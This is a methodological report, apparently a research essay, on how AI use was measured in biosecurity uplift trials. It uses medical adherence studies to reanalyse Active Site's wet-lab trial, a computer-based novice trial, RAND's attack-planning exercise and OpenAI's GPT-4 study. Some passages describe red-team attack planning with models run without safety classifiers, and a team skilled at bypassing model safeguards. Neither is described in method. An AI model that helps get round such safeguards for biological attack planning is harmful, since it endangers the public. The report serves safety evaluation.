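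The other two records were hardly better. The private computer questionnaire and the count of returned products each agreed with the blood test for 38 per cent of the women assigned tablets. Combining all three records in a statistical model did not help much. Given one user and one non-user of the tablets, the model would have correctly identified the non-user 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

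Researchers investigated why in several follow-up studies. According to van der Straten and colleagues, women had joined VOICE and stayed in it for the good health care and regular HIV tests, but were afraid of the products, and probably hid their non-use so they could remain in the trial. Counsellors had deliberately taken a non-judgemental approach, but this was not enough to ensure honest reporting. *Misreporting of product adherence in the MTN-003/VOICE trial for HIV prevention* (Montgomery, Mensch and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with former participants, who understood that honest reporting mattered but acknowledged that misreporting was widespread. Their accounts suggested that distrust of research, rumours in clinic waiting rooms and the power staff had over participants contributed to it.

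These explanations are also self-reports, from people whose earlier self-reports were false. They may be more trustworthy when the interviewer already knows the participant's drug results. After the trial, van der Straten, Montgomery and colleagues (2015) showed women their own results and found that this seemed to encourage frank discussion (*Disclosure of pharmacokinetic drug results to understand nonadherence*). According to the Microbicide Trials Network, which ran VOICE, some women never started using the product, some stopped, and others changed the dose or used it mainly around clinic visits.

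### The Coronary Drug Project: people who take placebos faithfully

There was no direct way to tell from VOICE how different its users and non-users were. This was possible in an earlier trial, the Coronary Drug Project, because it recorded how faithfully participants took a placebo. The trial enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack and compared several drugs with a placebo. One of the drugs was clofibrate, which alters blood fat levels. After five years, 20.0 per cent of the clofibrate group and 20.9 per cent of the placebo group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain.

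About a third of the men in each group had taken less than 80 per cent of their pills, according to *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*. This raised the question of whether clofibrate had helped the men who took it properly. The project's researchers published the death rates in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980, and Murray and Hernán (2016) reproduce them in *Adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*.

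| Five-year mortality | Took at least 80% of pills | Took less than 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Clofibrate | 15.0% | 24.6% |
| Placebo | 15.1% | 28.2% |

The gap in deaths between men who took their pills and men who didn't was even larger in the placebo group (second row) than in the clofibrate group (first row), so the first row alone is not good evidence for the drug. Since a placebo is very unlikely to prevent deaths on this scale, men who took their pills must have differed from men who didn't in ways that affected their survival. Adjusting for 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, including age, smoking and medical history, only reduced the gap in the placebo group from 13.1 percentage points to 9.4. The gap was this large even though the researchers had already excluded volunteers who took less than 80 per cent of their placebo pills during a two-month trial period.

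Other trials have found the same pattern. In the James Lind Library's *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, Curt Furberg describes a trial of aspirin after heart attacks. Among participants given placebo, 5.1 per cent of those who adhered well died, against 22.0 per cent of those who adhered poorly. He also cites a meta-analysis, a pooled analysis of many studies, in which good adherence to placebo was associated with roughly half the odds of death.

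One explanation is that people who take pills as instructed also look after themselves in other ways, which would make adherence a sign of what kind of person someone is. Another is that getting sicker may lead a patient to stop taking pills, which would make adherence partly a result of the patient's health.

### Later attempts to remove the difference

The second explanation mattered a great deal. The 1980 analysis counted a man who missed a clinic visit as having taken no pills in that period. Men close to death often missed visits, so this rule classed some men as poor adherers because they were dying. In their reanalysis of the placebo group, Murray and Hernán instead assumed that a man who missed a visit was still taking his pills at the rate last recorded, and they dropped him from the analysis if he missed several visits in a row.

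Murray and Hernán also used information that the original researchers had collected but had no method for analysing. The 1980 analysis adjusted only for each man's health at the start of the trial. The reanalysis used largely the same characteristics but added the values recorded at later visits, so it could account for a man who developed heart failure in the third year and then stopped taking his pills. Its method, inverse probability weighting, gives more weight to men whose adherence was unusual for someone with their medical history. In the weighted data, good and poor adherers have similar recorded histories.

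These changes cut the gap to 2.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2.1 to 7.0. Much of the reduction came from treating missed visits differently. With the 1980 rule for missed visits and all the other changes, the gap was still 7.6 points.

Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, repeated the analysis with models that accounted for when each man died. Their estimates of the gap ranged from −0.7 to 4.5 points. They read this as confirmation that adjustment can largely remove the gap, but the intervals are wide. The interval around 4.5 runs from −6.3 to 15.3, which includes both zero and the gap reported in 1980.

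Adjustment that works in one trial may not work in the next. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* examined the Women's Health Initiative, a very large American study, and found that women who took their placebo faithfully had fewer heart attacks, strokes and breast cancers and were less likely to die. More than 800 recorded risk factors did not explain the association. Furberg concludes that the intention-to-treat analysis remains the safest. Murray and Hernán want researchers to report adjusted estimates beside it, which seems reasonable for trials that record a lot about participants during the trial. But researchers can't tell from the adjusted estimate alone whether the adjustment worked. They could check in the Coronary Drug Project because the true effect of a placebo was zero.

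### What carries over to AI trials

A usage log, like the VOICE blood test and unlike the VOICE interviews, does not depend on what participants remember or are willing to admit. It also has two advantages over the blood test. The first is that it records the time of every prompt. The VOICE samples were three months apart and could reveal only recent use, so a woman who took tablets just before each visit could have passed for a regular user. The second is that a log is available immediately. Most VOICE participants with no tenofovir in their blood at the first quarterly visit never had any later, but the researchers found this out only after the trial. Researchers running an uplift trial can see on the second morning who hasn't opened the chatbot, and fix any locked accounts. If they also urge reluctant participants to use it, they are testing access plus encouragement, and should report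 it that way.

A blood test detects tenofovir wherever the woman got it, but a log misses AI use on other accounts and devices, so researchers often have to ask participants about that use. VOICE suggests that they should generally believe participants who admit to breaking the rules and put much less trust in denials, even those made on a private questionnaire. The VOICE error rates can't be applied directly to uplift trials, because a control-arm participant who might lose a bonus has a motive to lie but less at stake than a woman who depended on a trial for her health care.

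A second difference is that tenofovir in the blood can act whether or not the woman understands how it works, whereas a chatbot's advice has no effect until the participant reads it, understands it and acts on it. The chat log records only that the advice appeared. In this respect the log is closer to the count of returned products in VOICE, which showed that tablets had left the clinic but not that anyone had swallowed them. If researchers require a minimum number of prompts, some participants may send them and ignore the replies. To find out whether participants followed the advice, researchers have to compare the conversations with laboratory notes or video of what participants did at the bench.

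In an uplift trial, too, use may partly reflect how a participant is doing. Some may turn to the chatbot because their cells are dying, so heavy use could be a sign of trouble, as missed visits were in the heart trial. Adjusting for this would require regular records of how each person's work was going, and probably more participants. Even with more than 2,000 men, Murray and Hernán's main estimate of the gap was imprecise.

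The complier formula does not require measuring all these differences, but Murray and Hernán warn that it requires extreme assumptions when a treatment has to continue over time. They consider it even more questionable when participants know which treatment they are getting and people in every arm might obtain the treatment. An uplift trial lasting several weeks fits this description fairly well. The formula is easier to defend for a single supervised session.

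Uplift trials also lack the placebo group that exposed the problem in the clofibrate trial. A partial substitute is to give everyone a similar task before anyone gets the chatbot. If the people who later use it most were already better at that task, at least some of their advantage at the end isn't due to the chatbot. Even if heavy and light users score equally on the first task, they may differ in other ways, such as patience.

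## The Active Site wet-laboratory trial

No biosecurity trial has a fuller public record of AI use than the one by Hong and colleagues, which took place from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to Active Site, the research non-profit that ran it, most of the 153 volunteers were science or engineering undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They attended 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had all the equipment they needed but minimal instructions, so they had to work out which protocols to follow. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to the AI arm and 76 to the control arm.

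The participants attempted five tasks: micropipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. The core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, which together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the trial used low-risk materials. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which arm they came from.

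| Outcome | AI arm | Control arm | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Micropipetting | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

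These are intention-to-treat results, and every interval includes zero. The AI arm did better on four of the five tasks. A statistical model that pooled all five estimated that the AI arm's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the control arm's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial was much less informative about the main outcome than its designers had hoped. They had planned for success rates of 40.4 per cent with AI and 18.8 per cent without, but only nine people completed the core tasks. With success that rare, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

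The result still surprised people. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists, to predict it. The median forecast was 27 per cent for the AI arm and 12 per cent for the control arm. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. Lowering the estimate makes more sense if participants in the AI arm actually used the AI.

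### How the researchers controlled and recorded use

Participants worked through a custom homepage on Chromebooks and smartphones supplied by the researchers. The researchers blocked AI tools, forbade study at home and limited help from other people. Control participants could read forums such as Reddit but could not post on them or use email, messaging apps or chatrooms, because someone might have given them live advice.

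Participants in the AI arm could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers blocked all other AI tools in this arm too, so that the quality of the help would vary less. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that developers add to stop answers to dangerous questions, so filters were probably not the reason any participant gave up on the chatbots.

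The treatment changed during the trial. Participants in the AI arm got GPT-5 on day 28, with twelve sessions left, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, with five left. This doesn't bias the comparison between the arms, since the control arm had neither model. But a token total for all eight weeks combines use of older and newer models, and a participant who asked most of their questions in July was mostly using the older ones.

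The researchers recorded activity on the devices with Veriato, commercial software for monitoring computer users, and Webtime Tracker, a browser extension that measures time spent on websites. These programs tracked which applications participants used, which documents they opened and how long each window was active. The researchers also ran scripts over the saved conversations to count the participants' messages, totalled each person's tokens by model developer, and counted image uploads and web searches. They surveyed the participants at the end. By contrast, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* used qualitative observations to document how its participants interacted with the AI.

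Several records are useful because each one misses something. For example, a participant who spends twenty minutes reading one long reply will look idle in a count of prompts but not in a record of active windows. The search counts also provide a check on the chat logs. Control participants ran more web searches than the AI arm did, as we would expect if the AI arm took some of its questions to the chatbots instead.

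### What the AI arm did

Token totals exist for 75 of the 77 people in the AI arm. The other two withdrew within 48 hours of the start without opening the tools. They are the only complete non-users identifiable from the records, although a few of the 75 had totals near zero.

At the high end, one participant used 1.4 million tokens. Participants averaged 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes in a four-hour session, which is a lot given that they didn't have to send any. But a few heavy users can raise the average, so it is weak evidence of how much the typical participant used the AI.

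The finding that 40 per cent of the AI arm never uploaded an image covers only the OpenAI and Google models, because the data from Anthropic's Claude did not include uploaded files. About a quarter of all tokens went through Claude. Anyone who uploaded images only to Claude is therefore counted in the 40 per cent, so the true share may be lower.

The share is still strikingly high for laboratory work, in which a novice often has to judge whether cells look healthy. The four-hour course that everyone took before the random draw included exercises on using the models' vision tools, so participants had been told about the feature. Perhaps they did not think of uploading images at the bench weeks later, or found it good enough to describe the problem in words. The number of images that participants uploaded did not predict success at cell culture either. Writing for METR (2026), a non-profit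 that measures what AI systems can do, trial co-author Luca Righetti says researchers need more data to know whether uploading images helps.

In the surveys, even the AI arm rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks 2 and 8, AI users became less confident that the models were helpful, while people without access became more confident. Hong and colleagues suggest that video may teach manual technique better than text.

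Eight-week totals can't show whether participants used the chatbots less over time, as they may have if they lost confidence in them. Someone who sent 800 prompts in the first month and none in the second would look like a steady user. Counting prompts by week and by task would reveal the difference. A decline would also matter for the result, because the later core task, virus production, was open only to participants who had already kept cells alive, and some may have reached it just as they were giving up on the AI.

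### Why heavy users' results do not measure the effect of use

Hong and colleagues checked whether participants who used the AI more, measured by average tokens per session, were more likely to succeed at cell culture. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95 per cent interval 0.71 to 2.73). The researchers take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship.

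The interval is too wide to support much of a conclusion. For a participant with the AI arm's average chance of success, 69 per cent, an odds ratio of 1.39 would raise that chance to about 75 per cent, but the ends of the interval correspond to 61 and 86 per cent. The data are therefore compatible with one step up in use lowering the chance of success by 8 percentage points or raising it by 17, which is more than the whole difference between the arms.

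Even a precise estimate would not be causal, because participants chose how much to ask the AI. Some may have asked more because their cells were dying, and others because they were hard-working, which would also have led them to take more care with their cells.

Participants in the trial who scored a standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (interval 1.24 to 2.94). If good reasoners needed fewer questions to get the same help, a comparison of heavy and light users would make the AI look less useful than it was. Only 127 people took the test, and they took it at the end, which limits how well the researchers could adjust for the scores.

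Token counts also match the outcome poorly, because a session's tokens cover everything the participant asked that day, and participants could work on several tasks in parallel. Someone might have used most of their tokens on molecular cloning and hardly asked the AI about cell culture. Researchers with the full conversations could sort the questions by task and at least relate help with cell culture to success at cell culture.

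Experience with AI before the trial is a fairer basis for comparison, because assignment can't have changed it. Hong and colleagues also found no sign that more experienced users benefited more from access. In the AI arm, people who reported more experience with language models had slightly lower odds of success at cell culture (0.78 times per standard deviation), whereas in the control arm they had slightly higher odds (1.35 times). The difference between the arms could easily be due to chance. Experience was also self-reported, and someone who has used a chatbot to write essays for two years may be no better than a beginner at asking about a contaminated flask.

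A causal answer would need a trial that randomises the amount or quality of use. Researchers could give part of the AI arm weekly coaching, for example, or limit the number of prompts for some participants.

### What the control arm admitted

The exit survey asked the control group whether they had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT during the study. Of the 76 control participants, 65 said never, two said once and two said occasionally, which the survey defined as up to a quarter of sessions. Nobody chose "often". The other seven did not answer, either because they declined the survey when they withdrew or because the researchers had lost touch with them.

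In the VOICE trial of HIV prevention, women's admissions of not taking the drug were much more reliable than their denials. If the same is true here, the four reported users are a minimum. But the control arm's denials have support that the VOICE interviews lacked, because participants in the laboratory used monitored devices with AI tools blocked, and safety officers watched them work. To use AI there, someone would have had to find a tool that the researchers had missed or use their own phone.

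AI use on evenings and weekends is harder to judge. The rules forbade homework but could not be enforced then, and a participant could have asked a chatbot at home why the day's cells had died. The survey may have missed some of this use because its answers counted use by session. Someone who followed the rules in the laboratory but asked ChatGPT a question on the way home might have felt justified in ticking "never". Participants also stood to receive a bonus for completing the protocol, which gave anyone who broke the rules a reason not to report it. Future trials could ask separately about use inside and outside the laboratory.

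### A per-protocol analysis based on attendance

Hong and colleagues also reported results for their per-protocol set, which they used to estimate the effect "under ideal adherence conditions". They did not define this set as the people in the AI arm who used AI and the people in the control arm who didn't.

To be in the set, a participant had to meet conditions for both engagement and completion. Engagement meant at least one documented interaction with what their arm provided. A question to a chatbot counted, but so did a web search or attending a training event. Completion meant attending at least 35 of the 39 sessions or succeeding at all five tasks before the end. A session counted if the participant stayed for at least 90 per cent of it. A three-person committee that did not know the participants' arms decided who qualified, using attendance logs and the times at which participants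 completed tasks.

Almost anyone who came to the laboratory regularly would have met the engagement condition. Tomasz, the invented participant who learned from videos and never opened the chatbot, would have qualified with a single search. Priya, who secretly asked a chatbot for help while in the control arm, would also have qualified. The per-protocol set therefore consists of people who attended regularly, and readers can't use it to learn what happens when everyone in the AI arm uses AI.

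The set contains 64 people from each arm, including all nine who completed the core tasks, so using it barely changes the main outcome. The completion rates become 6.3 per cent for the AI arm and 7.8 per cent for the control arm. The researchers consider the difference material only for cell culture.

| Cell culture | AI arm | Control arm | Difference | P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 0.059 |
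| Per-protocol set | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 0.025 |
| People left out | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2 of 12 (17%) | −1 point | not tested |

The last row, calculated by subtraction from the first two, explains the change. Nearly all the excluded participants failed, whichever arm they were in. Someone who stops coming after two weeks can't keep cells alive for long, with or without a chatbot. Excluding these people removes a group in which AI made no visible difference, so the difference among the rest is larger. This can happen even if nobody in the per-protocol set used AI more.

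Excluding the dropouts to get P = 0.025 may have introduced bias as well as removing noise. Attendance comes after assignment, so the regular attenders in the two arms may be different kinds of people. If the AI kept some discouraged participants coming who would otherwise have quit, the AI arm's attenders would include more strugglers. The analysis left out nearly equal numbers from the two arms, 13 and 12, which is reassuring, but different kinds of people could have left each arm for different reasons.

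The P values are also one-sided, so they count only differences in the AI's favour. Two-sided values would be roughly twice as large. Cell culture was one of five tasks the researchers tested separately. They chose not to correct for testing several outcomes because they considered each task to reflect a distinct skill. The simplest correction would require a P value below 0.01, and neither figure is that low.

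Other evidence suggests that the AI helped with cell culture. Participants in the AI arm completed the task about six days sooner on average over the eight weeks, and typically made three attempts instead of four. Both comparisons include everyone assigned to either arm. A modest benefit on this task seems more likely than not, even without the per-protocol set.

The attendance rule has one advantage over a rule about AI use, which is that it applies equally to both arms. If the researchers had kept only the regular AI users in the AI arm, they would have compared people who chose to use AI with a control arm that had no such choice. The same bias undermined the heart-drug comparison. The word "adherence" is more of a problem than the rule itself, because readers of a trial about AI will naturally take it to mean AI use.

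Hong and colleagues registered the analysis plan after the trial had started but before anyone analysing the data knew which arm was which. They describe specifying in advance effects on success at the core tasks, success at each task and the time taken, but no effect of actually using AI. For events such as withdrawals and rule-breaking, they chose the treatment-policy strategy, which analyses all participants in the arm they were assigned to. The plan does not seem to have treated leaving the chatbot unopened as such an event, since participants in the AI arm were free not to use it.

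### Correcting the results for non-use and contamination

The published counts allow a rough estimate of the effect among compliers, the people who would use AI only if assigned to it. The calculation below is this report's own and does not come from Hong and colleagues.

It counts anyone who used AI at all as a user. That makes 75 users among the 77 people in the AI arm, assuming that everyone with a token total sent at least one prompt. In the control arm it makes 4 of 76. The difference in use is

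75/77 − 4/76 = 0.974 − 0.053 = 0.92

Dividing by this raises the cell-culture difference from 13.6 to 14.7 points and changes the difference on the core tasks from −1.4 to −1.5. The correction is small because nearly everyone followed their assignment, at least by this loose definition. The main uncertainty is the number of hidden users in the control arm, so the table shows results for several assumed numbers.

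| AI users in the control arm | Difference in use | Effect on cell culture | Effect on the core tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 13.9 points | −1.4 points |
| The 4 who admitted it | 0.92 | 14.7 points | −1.5 points |
| Those 4 and the 7 with no data | 0.83 | 16.4 points | −1.7 points |
| Half the arm (38 people) | 0.47 | 28.6 points | −2.9 points |

The seven people with no data had probably dropped out, so counting all of them as users is already pessimistic. Only contamination on the scale of the last row would change the conclusion for cell culture, and that seems very unlikely given the blocks and the monitoring. For the core tasks, the estimate stays negative at any level of non-use or contamination as long as the AI arm has more users than the control arm, because it is a negative number divided by a positive one.

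Correcting for use doesn't make the results more certain. With the difference in use fixed at 0.92, the interval for cell culture runs from about −2 to 30 points, so it still includes zero. The formula also assumes that being assigned to the AI arm affects success only through using AI, which is hard to guarantee over eight weeks when participants know which arm they are in.

A cruder argument works without the formula. Suppose the two people who left in the first 48 hours had stayed, used the AI and completed the core tasks. The AI arm would then have had 6 successes among 77 people, or 7.8 per cent. Suppose also the four control participants who admitted using AI were all among that arm's five successes, and all four would have failed without it. The control arm would then have had 1 success among 76, or 1.3 per cent. Even under these far-fetched assumptions, the difference would be 6.5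 points, less than a third of the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for.

Chance could have hidden a larger effect than non-use could. The interval for the core tasks extends to 6.9 points in the AI's favour. A true effect of 21.6 points among users would shrink to 6.9 between the arms only if the share of participants using AI differed by about 0.32. Roughly two thirds of the AI arm would have had to ignore the AI entirely, and the logs rule that out.

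Non-use slightly reduced the trial's statistical power, but the low success rate reduced it far more. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference in use between the arms, so a difference of 0.92 reduces power about as much as losing 15 per cent of the participants.

### What shallow use leaves open

The same arithmetic gives a different result if "use" means using the AI well. Suppose a third of the AI arm asked good questions, uploaded photographs and checked the answers, while the other two thirds got nothing from their prompts. A benefit of about 20 points for the skilled third, nearly as large as the effect the researchers had planned for, could still fit within the interval for the core tasks. The logs don't rule this out, because a count of 23 prompts a day doesn't measure how good the prompts were.

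Writing for METR, Righetti similarly says that trials like this one measure a model's capability together with the participants' ability to use it, and that many participants may be slow to learn. Hong and colleagues likewise warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also point out that many benchmarks on which models do well consist of questions experts wrote in technical language.

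The saved conversations suggest a further explanation, that the advice itself was often bad. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes the review of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, both of which had helped with the trial. The transcripts suggest that a lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from working with one's hands, was not the only obstacle, though many people had assumed it was. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and a 2026 model gets both right.

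This weakens the case that participants would have succeeded if they had used the AI more. A person who faithfully followed wrong advice could do worse than one who ignored it. The AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm at completing the molecular cloning task, which involves choosing and assembling DNA fragments, but the difference could easily be due to chance. According to Active Site, the AI arm did better at every step of that task except the last.

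Bad advice and unskilled use are hard to separate, however, because a vague question often gets a wrong answer. Oskar, the invented participant who described his cells badly in words, might have received good advice if he had sent a photograph. Researchers could separate the two by having experts rewrite a sample of the questions that got wrong answers, then putting both versions to the same model. Better use would have helped if only the expert's version gets a correct answer, but the model is at fault if both versions get wrong ones.

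Researchers would also need to find out whether participants acted on the advice. The trial kept laboratory notebooks as well as conversations, so researchers could compare what a model recommended with what the participant then did. This is slow work, and Righetti lists searching hundreds of pages for wrong advice among the problems that future trials will have to solve.

The trial took four people more than a year and cost 1.9 million dollars, but Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle to new trials than money. He proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, and Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected little change at first, with a median prediction that the AI arm would succeed on the core tasks 7 per cent of the time in a 2026 repeat, rising to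 11 per cent by 2030.

If a repeat of the trial finds a larger effect, the models may have improved or people may have become better at using them. The 2025 conversations would help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could ask the new models the old questions, which would hold the users' skill fixed, and compare the new participants' questions with the old ones. They could do neither if the first trial had recorded only each participant's assigned arm.

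## Biosecurity trials done at a computer

Most misuse trials involve no laboratory work. Participants answer biology questions, write code or draft plans. These tasks are cheaper than growing cells and leave a digital record of much of the work. But participants can open a chatbot in another browser tab, so it is harder for researchers to keep AI out of the control arm.

Zhang and colleagues ran the most detailed public trial of this kind. They gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets, on subjects such as virology troubleshooting and the design of DNA fragments, with time limits of 1.5 to 13 hours. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The AI arm did better on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology task, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the arms scored about the same.

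There were two groups of novices. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between the arms from task to task in a fixed pattern. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and knew Python, did the coding tasks. They were each randomly assigned to one arm, and most did a single task.

### What the platform recorded

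Participants in the AI arm used a platform that offered models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Zhang and colleagues encouraged them to use it but did not require it. The platform automatically logged every query except those to Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes a long report. Participants had to upload those reports themselves. They used Deep Research on 37.5 per cent of the AI arm's tasks, so the automatic log is incomplete for those tasks.

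In both arms, participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, with a confidence score from 1 to 100. They also kept notes in a new document for each task and wrote a short reflection at the end.

Despite all these records, the published account of AI use is limited. It gives each model's share of the messages (Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most, at 33.5 per cent), but not how many messages a typical participant sent or how many tasks in the AI arm involved no messages. The best evidence against widespread non-use comes from the participants' writing. An AI model that was not told which arm each text came from searched the texts for signs of particular behaviours. It found that 93.5 per cent of the AI arm had used AI to look something up, 80.5 per cent had asked AI for a direct answer, and 72.7 per cent had also done research without AI.

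Access to a particular model did not reliably show whether participants used it. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the trial and became available on the platform immediately, but only 11 per cent of participants used it.

The control arm's records are weaker. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools in their laboratory trial, whereas Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on a rule against using AI models. Their control participants also had to search with Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries. Zhang and colleagues describe no proctor, screen recording or software block. Most participants on the written tasks were staff working on site, but the paper doesn't report where the coders worked. It also doesn't report whether the platform's log showed any violations or whether the researchers excluded anyone.

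The researchers also report that a few participants found questions from two of the sets, Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, posted in full online. They stopped collecting data early for Humanity's Last Exam. For LAB-Bench, where few questions were affected, they asked participants not to look at the answers.

The participants' writing doesn't show reliably how much AI the control arm used. The automated search labelled 22 per cent of control participants "LLM refusal", nearly as many as in the AI arm (25 per cent), although control participants should have had no model that could refuse their requests. The published codebook doesn't define the label. Control participants had to write about the obstacles that an AI model might have helped them overcome, so the search probably misread some of their remarks. But some of them may have used a model, and someone would have to read the texts to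 rule that out.

### How hidden use would change the ratio

The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Most readers will think "4.16 times more accurate" compares the chances themselves. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, which is about 3.4 times as high.

If some control participants secretly used AI and it helped them, the control arm's accuracy would have been below 5 per cent without it, so the true ratio is higher than the measured one. The calculation below uses the rounded accuracies and assumes that control participants who cheated did as well as the AI arm.

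| Control tasks done with hidden AI | Control accuracy without AI | Ratio of accuracies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 3.4 | 12 points |
| 10 per cent | 3.7% | 4.6 | 13 points |
| 20 per cent | 2.0% | 8.5 | 15 points |

The ratio changes much more than the difference because its denominator is small. If hidden AI use reached about 29 per cent, it would account for every correct answer in the control arm, and the ratio would have no upper limit. Contamination therefore makes the size of the ratio uncertain, but it doesn't undermine the finding that AI helped.

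A single participant could have contaminated the written tasks on the scale of the table's middle row. The ten participants made close to 400 attempts in total. If they shared the work evenly, one who always cheated when assigned to the control arm would have contaminated about a tenth of that arm's written tasks.

Alternating between arms could also have biased the result. Someone who learned virology from a chatbot on Monday would still know it on Tuesday in the control arm, which would make AI look less useful than it was. But someone who was used to the chatbot might put less effort into working without it, which would make AI look more useful than it was. One control participant complained of "resorting to Reddit" for facts that an AI model could have supplied. Logs of AI use can't show either effect, because both can occur even when participants follow the rules.

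### Why models alone often beat the people using them

On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory technique, models working alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. Scale AI, which ran the trial with SecureBio, concludes in its summary that a model's capability doesn't determine the risk by itself, because a lot depends on how people use the model.

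The gap is smaller or absent on other sets. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 0.413, almost exactly the average for models alone (0.411). On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 0.278 and beat even the best model, which scored 0.211. The average model is also a fairer standard than the best one, because novices had no way of knowing which model was best. A novice could roughly match the average by pasting each question into a model chosen at random and copying the answer.

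Novices who fell short of that may have failed to ask, asked badly or ignored a good answer. Zhang and colleagues' records could help tell these apart.

If a participant didn't ask the AI about all or part of a task, the log will be empty or incomplete. Many of the questions required participants to pick every correct statement from a list of up to ten. Someone might have asked about three statements and guessed the rest, and this would look like ordinary use in a count of messages.

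Researchers could find poor queries by checking whether the same model usually does better with the original question than with the participant's version. In the laboratory trial, they could make a similar check using experts' rewordings, but the check is easier in a computer-based trial because each question comes with a marking scheme. Participants in the computer-based trial noticed that the way they asked affected the answers. One found that a model's answer changed depending on whether the prompt included the answer choices. Another got generic advice about cloning until they asked for exact coordinates.

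Comparing the half-hourly guesses with the model's answers would help researchers find good answers that participants didn't use. If the model gave the correct answer at 10.40 and the participant's guess at 11.00 was still wrong, the participant either missed the answer or didn't believe it. The comparison would also show when a participant replaced a correct guess with a model's wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues lean towards the explanation that participants trusted the models too little. Judging by what participants wrote, 83.1 per cent tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9 per cent were unsure which model to believe. One participant had to do outside research after Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether water would work in a procedure. Participants who deferred more to the models also tended to do better.

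This association is weak evidence about the cause. It comes mainly from what participants wrote about their work, and people may not remember or mention an answer they ignored. Participants may also have deferred more readily on easy questions, where the models agreed with one another and were usually right. Matching the conversations to the half-hourly guesses would be a better test.

The cause matters for forecasts of misuse. If novices mostly asked poor questions, a few hours of practice or a better interface could increase uplift even if the models did not improve. If they mostly ignored good answers, uplift could rise as people come to trust AI more, although they would then also accept more of its mistakes.

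### Two trials from 2024

Two earlier trials also made the use of AI optional, and their logs change how we should read the results. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND exercise in which teams of three played attackers planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two AI models from summer 2023, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. Experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale. Plans from teams with AI access scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that chance could easily explain.

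The chat logs showed that LLM A had refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". On the biology in particular, these teams often worked much like the control teams, despite having access to AI. The result is therefore evidence about a model with those safeguards, and much weaker evidence about what the model could have done without them.

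The logs also kept researchers from wrongly crediting the AI for a high score. RAND added a team of people skilled at getting round AI safeguards, and its plan scored highest of all, although fewer experts rated it and it didn't go through a review that had lowered the other scores. The logs and interviews indicated that the biological part of the plan came mainly from careful reading of scientific papers, and that the team hadn't relied on the model for its main tactics either.

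OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had internet access only, and the other half also had GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

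OpenAI controlled AI use more tightly than Zhang and colleagues did. Participants worked in live, proctored sessions of up to five hours. The experts worked at a secure site without their phones, and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI warned control participants that it would disqualify them for using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. OpenAI doesn't report whether it disqualified anyone, which matters because disqualifications can bias a comparison just as dropouts can.

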